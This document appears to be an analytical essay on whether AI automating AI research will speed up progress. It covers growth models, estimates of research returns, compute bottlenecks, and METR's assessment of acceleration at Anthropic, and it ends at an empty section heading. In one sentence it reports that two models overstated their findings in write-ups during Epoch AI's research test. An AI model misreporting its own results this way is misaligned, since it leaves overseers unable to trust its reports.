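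The index covers more subjects than METR's tasks and doesn't depend on human times, so it is a useful check on METR's results. Its acceleration around 2024 makes it less likely that METR's faster trend is only an effect of task choice. But the two measures aren't fully independent, since both rely on work that a computer can mark, and developers train their models for that kind of work. Index points also have no natural meaning. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's staff, and none met the standard expected of an employee, including the two at the top of the index.

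Researchers can avoid the ceiling on benchmark scores by tracking the cost of reaching a fixed score. In September 2026, Epoch estimated that this cost had been falling about 13-fold a year, or by about 92%. Transistors, which improved fastest among the 51 technologies with both cost and production records, became about 39% cheaper a year.

Some of that difference arises because a score is most expensive when the first model reaches it, and later developers can aim smaller models at a target they know is achievable. Transistor prices don't fall through this kind of catching up. Companies may also sell below cost to win customers, as with solar panels. The falling price of an old score measures how quickly existing abilities become cheaper, which can continue even if the best models stop improving.

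Lower prices matter for takeoff in their own right. If prices kept falling 13-fold a year, a company with a fixed budget could run 169 times as many copies of today's AI researcher after two years. But Epoch's rate comes from past prices, so extending it for two years is the same kind of forecast as extending METR's seven-month trend.

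## What happens to the curve when AI does part of the research?

When AI takes over part of AI research, progress speeds up, but the extra speed fades unless automation keeps advancing. Even full automation leads to lasting acceleration only if software improves fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Most estimates are close to that threshold, but some of them fall well below it if experiments need computing power that extra researchers can't replace.

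### Past trends relied on growing effort

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats long-run growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. In the industries, products and firms it examines, research effort rose substantially while productivity fell sharply. Doubling the density of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, an increase of about 6.6% a year over 45 years. Moore's law could leave out research effort only because that effort grew steadily.

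AI research has needed much faster growth in effort. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimate that OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Five more years at that pace would take 70 times as many people. Hiring therefore has to slow down, and automation may at first only make up for the researchers who would otherwise have been hired.

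### The growth model

Most economic models of an intelligence explosion use an equation that Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces to the economist Charles Jones. Let S be the level of AI software and E the research effort. Then

growth rate of S = E^L × S^(−B)

The exponent L measures how much extra effort helps. It is usually below 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If L is 0.6, doubling the effort raises the growth rate by 52%. B measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If B is 0.5 and effort stays constant, the growth rate falls by 29% each time the software level doubles.

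Suppose that people do all the research and their effort grows at a steady rate n. Growth in S stays constant only when the two effects cancel, which happens at

growth rate of S = (L/B) × n = r × n

The ratio r, the returns to software research, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 1.2 and effort grows 10% a year, software improves by about 12% a year. If effort stops growing, improvement continues but slows.

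For chips, the equation gives an r of about five, since density grew at a logarithmic rate of 0.35 a year and research effort at 0.064. That is higher than almost any estimate for AI software, yet chip progress didn't explode, because better transistors didn't replace the engineers. Assuming L is 1, freezing the industry's research effort in the early 1970s would have lengthened the doubling time from two years to nearly eight over the next 45 years.

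Full automation links E to S. If new software halves the computing power that an AI researcher needs, the same hardware can run twice as many researchers, so E rises in proportion to S. The growth rate is then proportional to S^(L − B). Growth slows down if r is below 1, is exponential if r equals 1, and is hyperbolic if r is above 1.

The table shows all three cases with L = 0.6 and a starting growth rate of 1 a year, so software at first doubles about every eight months. The first row shows what a constant human workforce would achieve without automation.

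| Case | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No automation, B = 0.75 | 2.1 | 3.4 | 8.0 | 13 |
| Full automation, B = 0.75 (r = 0.8) | 2.5 | 5.7 | 42 | 192 |
| Full automation, B = 0.6 (r = 1) | 2.7 | 7.4 | 148 | 2,981 |
| Full automation, B = 0.5 (r = 1.2) | 2.9 | 9.3 | 1,024 | 9.8 million |

After one year, the three automated cases differ by only 13%. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also tend to be more volatile, which suggests that one improving this fast would have yearly shocks of about a factor of two. A year of data therefore could not distinguish the cases. By year five they differ by a factor of 25, and the last case reaches infinity in year ten.

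Automation also matters when r is below 1. With r at 0.8, growth slows, but after five years software is still five times better than a constant human workforce would have made it.

The assumption that E rises in proportion to S treats more AI researchers as equivalent to better ones. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that enough first-year computer science students would then be better at AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Ord calls this kind of growth a labour explosion, because the number of workers grows but their intelligence doesn't. A real takeoff would probably involve both more workers and smarter ones, and nobody knows how much more research a given gain in intelligence would produce.

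### When AI does half the work

Suppose a research project takes ten days and AI learns to do half of the work instantly. The other half still takes five days, so research at most doubles in speed. If AI does a share f of the work, research can speed up by a factor of at most 1/(1 − f). The same rule limits the speedup from parallel computer chips.

This assumes that every project needs the same mix of tasks. In practice, researchers can do more of whatever has become cheap, for example by running many extra analyses to avoid one difficult judgement. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is zero when the mix is fixed. Tadepalli's limit on research output, as a multiple of what the same people could produce without AI, is

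(1 − f)^(−1/(1 − σ))

| Share of tasks automated | Limit with σ = 0 | Limit with σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 5.9 |
| 80% | 5 | 62 |
| 90% | 10 | 370 |
| 95% | 20 | 2,200 |

Tadepalli takes 0.61 as the central value, within a range from 0 to 0.83. The 0.61 comes from an economic model whose elasticity is based on how machines replace workers across the economy, so it is weak evidence about AI research. The limits also require an unlimited supply of AI labour. A company with 1,000 researchers and enough hardware to run the equivalent of 500 more can get at most 1,500 researchers' worth of work, however many tasks it automates.

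A one-off gain in research effort speeds up progress only temporarily. Suppose L = 0.6, B = 0.5, and human effort grows fast enough to keep software growth at 1 a year. AI then doubles the total effort once, and human effort continues to grow as before. Software growth jumps to 1.52 a year, but falls to 1.26 after one year, 1.14 after two and 1.03 after five. The company ends up about ten months ahead of where it would have been, because it now has the research effort it would otherwise have had ten months later.

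Rising automation can keep growth high for longer. If σ is zero and AI takes over half of the remaining human work each year, research effort doubles every year on top of any hiring, provided there is enough AI labour. In the same example, growth would settle at about 1.8 a year. Just to replace OpenAI's recent growth in staff, AI would have to take over about 57% of the remaining human work each year, or 28% if σ is 0.61.

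For progress to keep accelerating without more people or hardware, AI has to drive the automation. Tadepalli shows that this requires efficiency to improve fast enough to supply more AI labour, and capability to improve fast enough to stop human tasks from holding progress back. If either is too slow, the acceleration eventually fades.

Tadepalli estimates capability from the growth of METR's time horizons since 2023, attributing 46% of that growth to software. The lengths of 96 METR tasks suggest that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. With σ at 0.61, capability is improving 3.45 times as fast as needed. Efficiency is improving only 1.07 times as fast as needed, so it is the more likely bottleneck.

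Both conditions hold in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, which vary the inputs across the range of published evidence. Tadepalli warns against treating this figure as the probability of an intelligence explosion. The capability estimate depends on METR's tasks having the same spread of lengths as the tasks in real AI research, although METR chose them as tests. But the efficiency condition was the more restrictive of the two in 80% of the simulations.

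Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) also conclude in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* that growth can be explosive even while people still do some tasks, if automation advances fast enough. Their model includes hardware and the rest of the economy, where higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, automating all software research and 5% of other research leads to infinite growth within six years.

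### Estimates of r

The simplest estimate of r divides the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli gets 1.07 by dividing logarithmic efficiency growth of 0.92 a year by logarithmic staff growth of 0.86 a year. The efficiency figure combines four estimates. The most relevant one, based on how much computing power a model needs to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science, is 1.17 a year and would give an r of 1.36 if used alone.

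Other researchers have studied whole fields of AI software. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* summarises early estimates for several fields, including computer chess. Davidson and Houlden use computer vision in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* Ho and Whitfill also cover language models. A 2025 report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson gives a range but no central value. Tadepalli collects most of these figures.

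| Source | Type of software | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | – | 1–4 |
| Tadepalli | Running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

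Only the language-model estimate has a range entirely above 1. The chess estimate is the lowest. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation and the economy, describes the data on the chess program Stockfish as by far the best available, but chess programs differ greatly from language models, so the chess estimate isn't necessarily the best one for forecasting takeoff.

Ho and Whitfill measured research effort on language models by counting published papers. This misses ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections in modern language models, which came largely from computer vision. Counting only the staff of AI companies misses academic research, which has probably grown more slowly. Including it would lower the estimated growth of effort and raise the estimate of r.

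Dividing one growth rate by another has a more basic problem. If L is 1, the growth model turns into Wright's law, with research effort in place of production. Sahal's result then applies, so the data would give a neat value of r even if software had improved for reasons unrelated to research effort. One such reason is growth in computing power. As GovAI points out, some software improvements help much more at a large scale, so part of the measured progress may have depended on hardware that was also growing. That would make r too high for a period when hardware is fixed.

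A rough comparison with the wartime production data suggests how large the error could be. Experience explained only about half of the fall in wartime production costs. If research effort likewise explained only half of the progress in language models, r would fall from 1.89 to about 0.95.

Other omissions make r too low. Most estimates cover only pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a model, and leave out later improvements. They also measure how efficiently models are trained, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently trained models run. Epoch AI reports that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. That would give an r of about 3, but cheaper hardware accounts for part of the fall.

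Tadepalli finds that learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. No simulation in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did.

Even a precise value of r would not determine how fast a takeoff would be. GovAI averages L and B across Ho and Whitfill's three fields, getting L = 1.40 and B = 1.01. With these averages, if software efficiency initially doubles every 4.5 months and nothing else slows progress, it becomes ten times faster than today in about 17 months.

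An L of 1.40 implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, which conflicts with the usual assumption that researchers duplicate some of each other's work. GATE cites a value of about 0.4 for human labour on Stockfish. With that L and the same r, the tenfold speed-up would take about four and a half years. Both forecasts are hyperbolic, but the one with the lower L gives people three times as long to notice the acceleration and respond.

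### Can more researchers replace computing power?

Testing ideas in AI research takes computing power, and automating the research doesn't by itself provide more computing power. In a forecast that assumes full automation and fixed hardware, millions of automated researchers would have to share the same computing power for experiments.

Ho and Whitfill estimate that about two-thirds of companies' research spending goes to computing power and one-third to people. In a standard economic formula that uses these shares as weights, extra labour without extra computing power has only a third of the effect. All their estimates of r then fall below 1, with the language-model estimate dropping from 1.89 to 0.63, so full automation would speed up progress but the acceleration would fade.

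This formula still allows enough labour to make up for any shortage of computing power. If labour and computing power are harder to substitute for each other, there is a limit to how fast research can go. Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a version in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold. That version sets a parameter, ρ, to −0.2. With equal weights on labour and computing power, the limit is 2^(−1/ρ), or 32. With ρ at −0.5 the limit is 4, and at −1 it is 2.

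A 30-fold limit on the research speed-up would still allow a very fast takeoff. At that limit, progress that now takes a year would take 12 days. Compute bottlenecks would prevent this only if they made the limit much lower, or if they became severe well before research reached it.

The historical data can support either view. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimate how easily AI companies can replace computing power with labour. In their basic model, the two are strong substitutes, which would allow an intelligence explosion. Their alternative model assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. In that model, substitution is nearly impossible, so extra labour achieves little without more computing power. Both estimates rely on limited data on research computing and wages.

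The two models differ mainly on whether small experiments can show what will work at a large scale. Suppose a company can run ten experiments near the size of its biggest AI model. If its software becomes more efficient and the biggest model grows by the same proportion, each experiment must grow too, so the company can still run only ten. A larger workforce could choose the experiments more carefully but couldn't increase their number.

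Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the algorithms that help most at scale also take the most computing power to find and test. For example, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, brings large gains in big training runs but relatively small ones in small runs. However, researchers already predict the results of large training runs from much smaller ones, and a vast automated workforce might learn to do this better.

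A reader of Davidson's post pointed out that the ratio of labour to computing power in AI research has changed by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard bottleneck. Davidson found this a compelling reason to expect a limit above 30 in the simple model. But he thought the argument was weaker if the scarce input was experiments near the largest scale, which is the input Whitfill and Wu's second model describes.

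In July, METR (2026) published a note by two of the economists behind a paper on AI's feedback into its own development. Within that feedback loop, they were most uncertain about how much improvements in AI would speed up algorithmic progress. They considered bottlenecks in data, training, experiments and the computing power for running AI systems, but didn't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. They could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

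### How fast can the feedback loop run?

The growth model also puts no limit on how much research can happen at once. GovAI estimates that OpenAI's computers could generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day, and that an AI system uses about 500,000 tokens to do what a human researcher does in a day. The computers could therefore do the work of about 20 million researchers, with an uncertainty range of 2 million to 200 million. If a company went from 2,000 researchers to 20 million with L at 0.6, the model would predict that progress would become 250 times faster on the first day.

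That is hard to believe, since experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, therefore adds a limit on how many researchers can usefully work at the same time. Technology such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents can raise this limit, but developing it also takes research.

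If the limit rises at least as fast as the AI workforce grows, the original model still holds. If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technology as a whole, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it rises even more slowly, growth could stay exponential, perhaps at a higher rate than before. In Trammell's model, an r below 1 still rules out an explosion on fixed inputs, but an r above 1 no longer guarantees one. Almost nobody has studied how fast the limit rises.

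AI systems should be easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share their results directly. But the copies may also make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein working with Niels Bohr.

Ord points out that growth is also limited by what he calls the generation time, the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop. A hyperbola can reach infinity only if this time shrinks towards zero. In GovAI's example, the third doubling of software efficiency takes about 2.6 months and the ninth takes 16 days, but training a leading model can take three months or more. Companies might get around this delay by repeatedly improving an existing model or by making training more efficient, though it isn't clear how far either approach can go.

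A minimum generation time would rule out infinite growth, but growth could still be faster than exponential, making takeoff very fast. In one of Ord's examples, the software level never becomes infinite, but its growth rate is proportional to the logarithm of the level. If software starts at 2 and the constant is 1 a year, it reaches about 6.6 after one year, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three.

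## Has automation already made AI progress faster?

Automation has probably already made AI progress faster, at least at Anthropic. In November 2026, METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before late 2025, and that AI accounted for most of the gain. The estimate is rough, and Anthropic withheld most of the evidence behind it. In direct tests, AI systems still do poorly at research that nobody has broken down into clear tasks for them.

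### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on far more access than outsiders usually get. According to a news summary, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, the computing power used to train models, headcount and AI use. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that they saw scores for unreleased models but neither asked for nor received access to the models themselves.

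Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but didn't pay it. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict checked the member's work.

METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts many benchmarks on one scale. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) reproduces METR's chart, where the new trend is about 29 points a year, so the old one was about 15.

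| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| AECI, other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1–2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement, including unpublished evidence | about 2, with 1.3 or 3 also plausible |

The 95% interval accounts only for error in each model's score, not for the choice of which models to fit or the assumptions about how difficulty varies across test questions. Brinsa reports that changing those assumptions moves the estimate between 1.1, which is hardly any speed-up, and 2.9. Brinsa also reports that METR thought most of these sets of assumptions fit the data about equally well.

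The estimate also depends on the baseline, and Anthropic's relatively slow progress before late 2025 may exaggerate the later rise. The estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. METR suggests this could be because the figures for Anthropic's earlier progress are too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

Most of the team settled on a twofold speed-up, relying on more than the index. The lower estimates were closer to what some forecasters had expected. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

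### A steeper trend or a single jump?

The rise could also have come partly from one unusually capable model. Claude Mythos Preview belongs to a larger family of models than Anthropic's earlier Opus series. Anthropic's own fit put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the old trend, or about five months of progress at the old rate. Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was only one point above the trend.

METR's data from unreleased models are evidence against a one-time jump with no lasting acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, adding the latest internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9, though someone could still argue from the public models alone that Mythos was a one-time jump. But dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate also fits the data quite well. If so, the lasting acceleration is about two-thirds of what METR's main figure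 implies.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024) raises the most difficult alternative to the view that AI has sped up its own development. The argument was added to this running thread after METR's report. The speed-up that came with reasoning models in 2024 roughly doubled the slope of Epoch's index, but almost all of it came from OpenAI's models, and Anthropic's trend didn't change. Nobody credited coding agents with that speed-up, because they weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's slope roughly doubled in late 2025. If Anthropic adopted large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did, that would explain its acceleration without any help from AI in the research.

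METR partly agrees, since it thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but it disagrees about what has kept progress fast since then. Public data aren't enough to settle the disagreement, because a new training method and a new source of research labour could both produce the same acceleration.

### How much did AI contribute?

METR could confidently rule out faster growth in training compute as a cause of the speed-up. Hiring was harder to rule out, and one researcher told METR that it was probably the biggest cause. Anthropic's employees did not agree on the cause. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the pace of progress has doubled, that means that without AI it would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

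Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share is below 50%. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a company whose researchers suddenly have more ideas to test has a strong reason to buy more research compute, the computing power used for experiments. Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

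With research compute fixed, effective labour must rise 3.5-fold to double software progress. If research compute rises in step with labour, each needs only to double, and labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. If other causes also account for a fifth of the acceleration, as METR's guess implies, AI's share falls to 44%.

A forecast should separate growth due to automation from growth due to buying more computing power, because an acceleration that relied heavily on such purchases would be hard to repeat every year. AI arguably deserves some of the credit for the purchases, since it made the extra computing power worth buying.

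Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outside estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, which is consistent with his claim about algorithms because researchers use computing power to find better ones.

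Kaplan's account also affects estimates of how much faster researchers must have become. Cotra (2026) calculates this speedup in three steps in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, though she didn't work on METR's assessment or see the redacted material.

If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to more than double its growth to double overall progress. When compute contributed a share s of the earlier growth, the growth rate of software must be multiplied by

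(2 − s)/(1 − s)

This gives a multiplier of 2.5 if compute contributed a third and 3 if it contributed half, the range Cotra starts from. The multiplier is smaller if algorithms dominated, as Kaplan reports. For example, it is 2.25 if compute contributed a fifth (s = 0.2).

Cotra then assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so speeding up software progress by a given factor requires multiplying labour by the square of that factor. Allowing for uncertainty about the size and cause of the speed-up, she gets a labour multiplier of 4 to 9. Ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones faster, so sustaining the speed-up takes more labour today than it did at the start. She settles on a multiplier of about 10, with wide uncertainty. A researcher with that uplift would get ten days' work done in a day, which is more useful than having ten assistants.

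Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure in informal Slack polls, where they voted with emoji reactions. On average, they said the best internal model made them 12 times faster in October. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Cotra's reasoning could easily have produced 4 or 20, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

### Measuring faster researchers

Self-reports have been a persistent problem. In April, Anthropic published a staff survey suggesting a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research asked what the survey question was and how long people spent answering it. In a wider survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. METR's own employees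 gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier studies in which people overestimated how much AI helped them.

Counting code avoids that bias but has others. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, calculated that eight times as much code implies that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output, though some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. The result also assumes that each new line is as good and as concise as code from before 2025, which is doubtful when code takes almost no effort to write.

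A controlled experiment is more convincing, and METR has piloted one. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning script run faster. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, so the newer model made them 1.8 times as fast.

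That is a large gain over a model only a few months older, and it leaves out whatever Opus 4.6 already added over working without AI. But making a script run faster is close to an ideal task for AI, since a timer immediately shows whether a change has worked. The test also didn't include choosing which script was worth improving.

### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's assessment, and it redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still say where redactions mattered and state its main conclusions freely. The redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

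The redactions cover the points on which outside critics most disagree with METR. Tadepalli and nostalgebraist are arguing about causes, and Cotra notes that METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current speed-up are among the redacted parts. METR wrote that even the private data was largely open to several plausible interpretations. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety.

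Small differences in wording can matter because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold near a twofold acceleration. In August, the company's public risk report described the acceleration as "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

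### How much research AI does by itself

Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on automation, which are easier to collect than figures on speed. GovAI reports that by August 2026, AI systems were doing 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier.

Different ways of extrapolating from those two numbers give very different forecasts. A straight line through them reaches 50% around the end of 2026 and 100% in November 2027. A logistic curve, a more natural choice for a share, reaches 50% in October 2026 and 90% in January 2027. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year.

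Automating 26% of the work doesn't by itself explain a tenfold gain in labour. If the mix of tasks were fixed, automating that share would make research at most 1.35 times as fast. To reach a factor of ten, people would also have to do the remaining 74% more than seven times as fast. AI does help with work that people still lead, and one researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement. But it is uncertain whether AI makes this work anywhere near seven times as fast.

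OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports that in October, the company's agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the research tasks that researchers gave them and that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

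The odds of success on the two-to-four-hour tasks almost tripled in seven months. However, the researchers chose which tasks to give the agents. The figures understate the improvement if researchers assigned harder work as they came to trust the agents, and overstate it if they learned to avoid tasks on which agents usually fail.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI is far less capable at real work than benchmark forecasts imply. Naam converts scores on Epoch's index into METR time horizons, which implies that a leading model on 1 September could complete 26.7-hour tasks 80% of the time. Internal estimates show agents reaching 80% reliability only on tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, so the benchmark-based figure is 133 and 177 times as high, respectively. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal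 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted.

A 12-minute horizon can grow slowly even while the success rate on tasks of several hours doubles. An agent may get much better at long tasks and still fail one short task in five, perhaps because the instructions were unclear or the right answer depended on something only a colleague knew. As noted earlier, METR's 80% horizon can shrink when a model improves at the hardest tasks, and the same could happen here.

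Naam answers several objections. One is that some of the companies' tasks may be impossible, which could matter a great deal at a threshold of 80%. If nobody could complete 15% of the tasks, an agent would have to succeed on 94% of the others to pass, and if more than 20% were impossible, no agent could have an 80% horizon. Another objection is that Anthropic may be well ahead of both companies. Anthropic hasn't released comparable data, so outsiders can't check.

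Naam's comparison is still a good reason not to assume that a model with a benchmark horizon of one working week can do a week of unsupervised research. It is weaker evidence about the rate of progress, because it covers only four months of data from one company.

Spending on AI shows how much researchers value its help, but not what they achieve with it. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, cites OpenAI figures for the 10% of its researchers who use AI most. Their use of internal coding agents rose from about $1,000 a day at the start of summer to over $7,000 by the end of August.

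### AI as an inventor

AI systems have mostly done badly when tested on doing research from start to finish. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their findings in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method and still didn't fully solve the task.

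In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions that human researchers had already answered in unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Similarly, in METR's tests of judgement, none of the evaluations that AI designed turned out to be useful.

These tests are small, and the first two used models that are no longer the best available. Matching a single invention is also a demanding standard, since most human researchers would fail to match a given breakthrough on demand. A published method is usually the best of many attempts, most of which go unreported.

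The results are compatible with METR's account of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life". The speed-up so far comes mainly from people using AI to try more of their own ideas. Even if an AI can't invent a training method, it may let a person test five methods in the time it used to take to test one.

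### Compounding or fading

Patel expects such failures to end soon. Earlier in 2026, Patel thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and then to at least match the best experts in every field by 2030, possibly as early as 2027.

The argument relies on mathematics, where AI went from failing at school competitions in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours in 2026. It did so largely by searching persistently and combining ideas from different areas. Patel quotes Ord's objection that current systems show very little sign of being able to ask powerful questions or open up new fields. That is a serious shortcoming in mathematics, where the aim is to understand, but AI companies mainly want methods that work. Patel thinks many such methods could be found by combining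 existing ideas. By this reasoning, the transformer could have appeared two years earlier, because researchers already knew most of what it required.

Epoch AI's test examines this claim almost directly, and the results so far count against Patel. Checking a new training method can also take more computing power than having a computer verify a mathematical proof, because some methods show their value only in large runs. Patel's forecast therefore depends on how much AI can learn from small experiments.

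Naam's September essay, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, instead fits a diminishing-returns curve to past progress. Critics question its choice of axes, which can largely determine the answer. Suppose that every doubling of research effort doubles software efficiency, so the feedback loop is strong enough to sustain exponential growth. If an index adds a fixed number of points for each doubling of efficiency, a chart of points against total effort will still flatten, because the points are on a logarithmic scale and the effort is on an ordinary one.

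The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan distinguishes automating tasks from speeding up progress. With automation, an employee may set up an experiment in an afternoon instead of a week but still wait just as long for the training run. If waiting, coordination and judgement take up most of the time, the share of automated work could approach 100% while models improve only a little faster.

Each argument implies a different slope for Anthropic's index over the next year. The numbers below are worked examples that start from the current slope of 29 points a year.

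| Argument | Slope in late 2027 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Compounding (Patel, Cotra) | above 29, or 58 if the pace doubles again | Better models keep adding research labour |
| Diminishing returns (Naam) | about 21 | AI's help stops growing while ideas get harder to find |
| Tasks are not progress (Narayanan) | little change, even if automation rises sharply | Other steps limit the pace |
| Late adoption of reasoning training (nostalgebraist) | about 29 | OpenAI's trend stayed roughly straight after its own break |

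The 21 comes from the growth model with the same values as in the earlier example of a one-off gain. A boost that makes software improve 1.9 times as fast fades to 1.4 times after a year if nothing adds to it. Cotra's reasoning also implies that AI has to provide more and more help just to keep progress at its new rate. If AI caused the speed-up, a slope that stayed at 29 would therefore mean that AI's contribution was still growing. The slope would not be evidence about automation if reasoning training caused the speed-up instead.

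Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR expects no obvious bottleneck to stop further acceleration over the next year. Cotra's naive extrapolation of a compounding speed-up reaches superintelligence within that year. A rise from 29 to 58 points a year should be visible even in noisy data, although Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. A fall from 29 to 21 would be much harder to detect, because reasonable analyses of the past year by METR already differ by more than that.

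## Do the curves assumed in takeoff models survive the historical test?

The curves in takeoff models have passed part of the historical test. Since early 2025, AI time horizons have grown much faster than METR's exponential trend, which doubles every seven months, and roughly as fast as the accelerating curve behind *AI 2027*, the best-known takeoff scenario. But an ordinary exponential with a shorter doubling time fits the data about equally well, and there are still no data on the takeoff itself.

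### Four models and their curves

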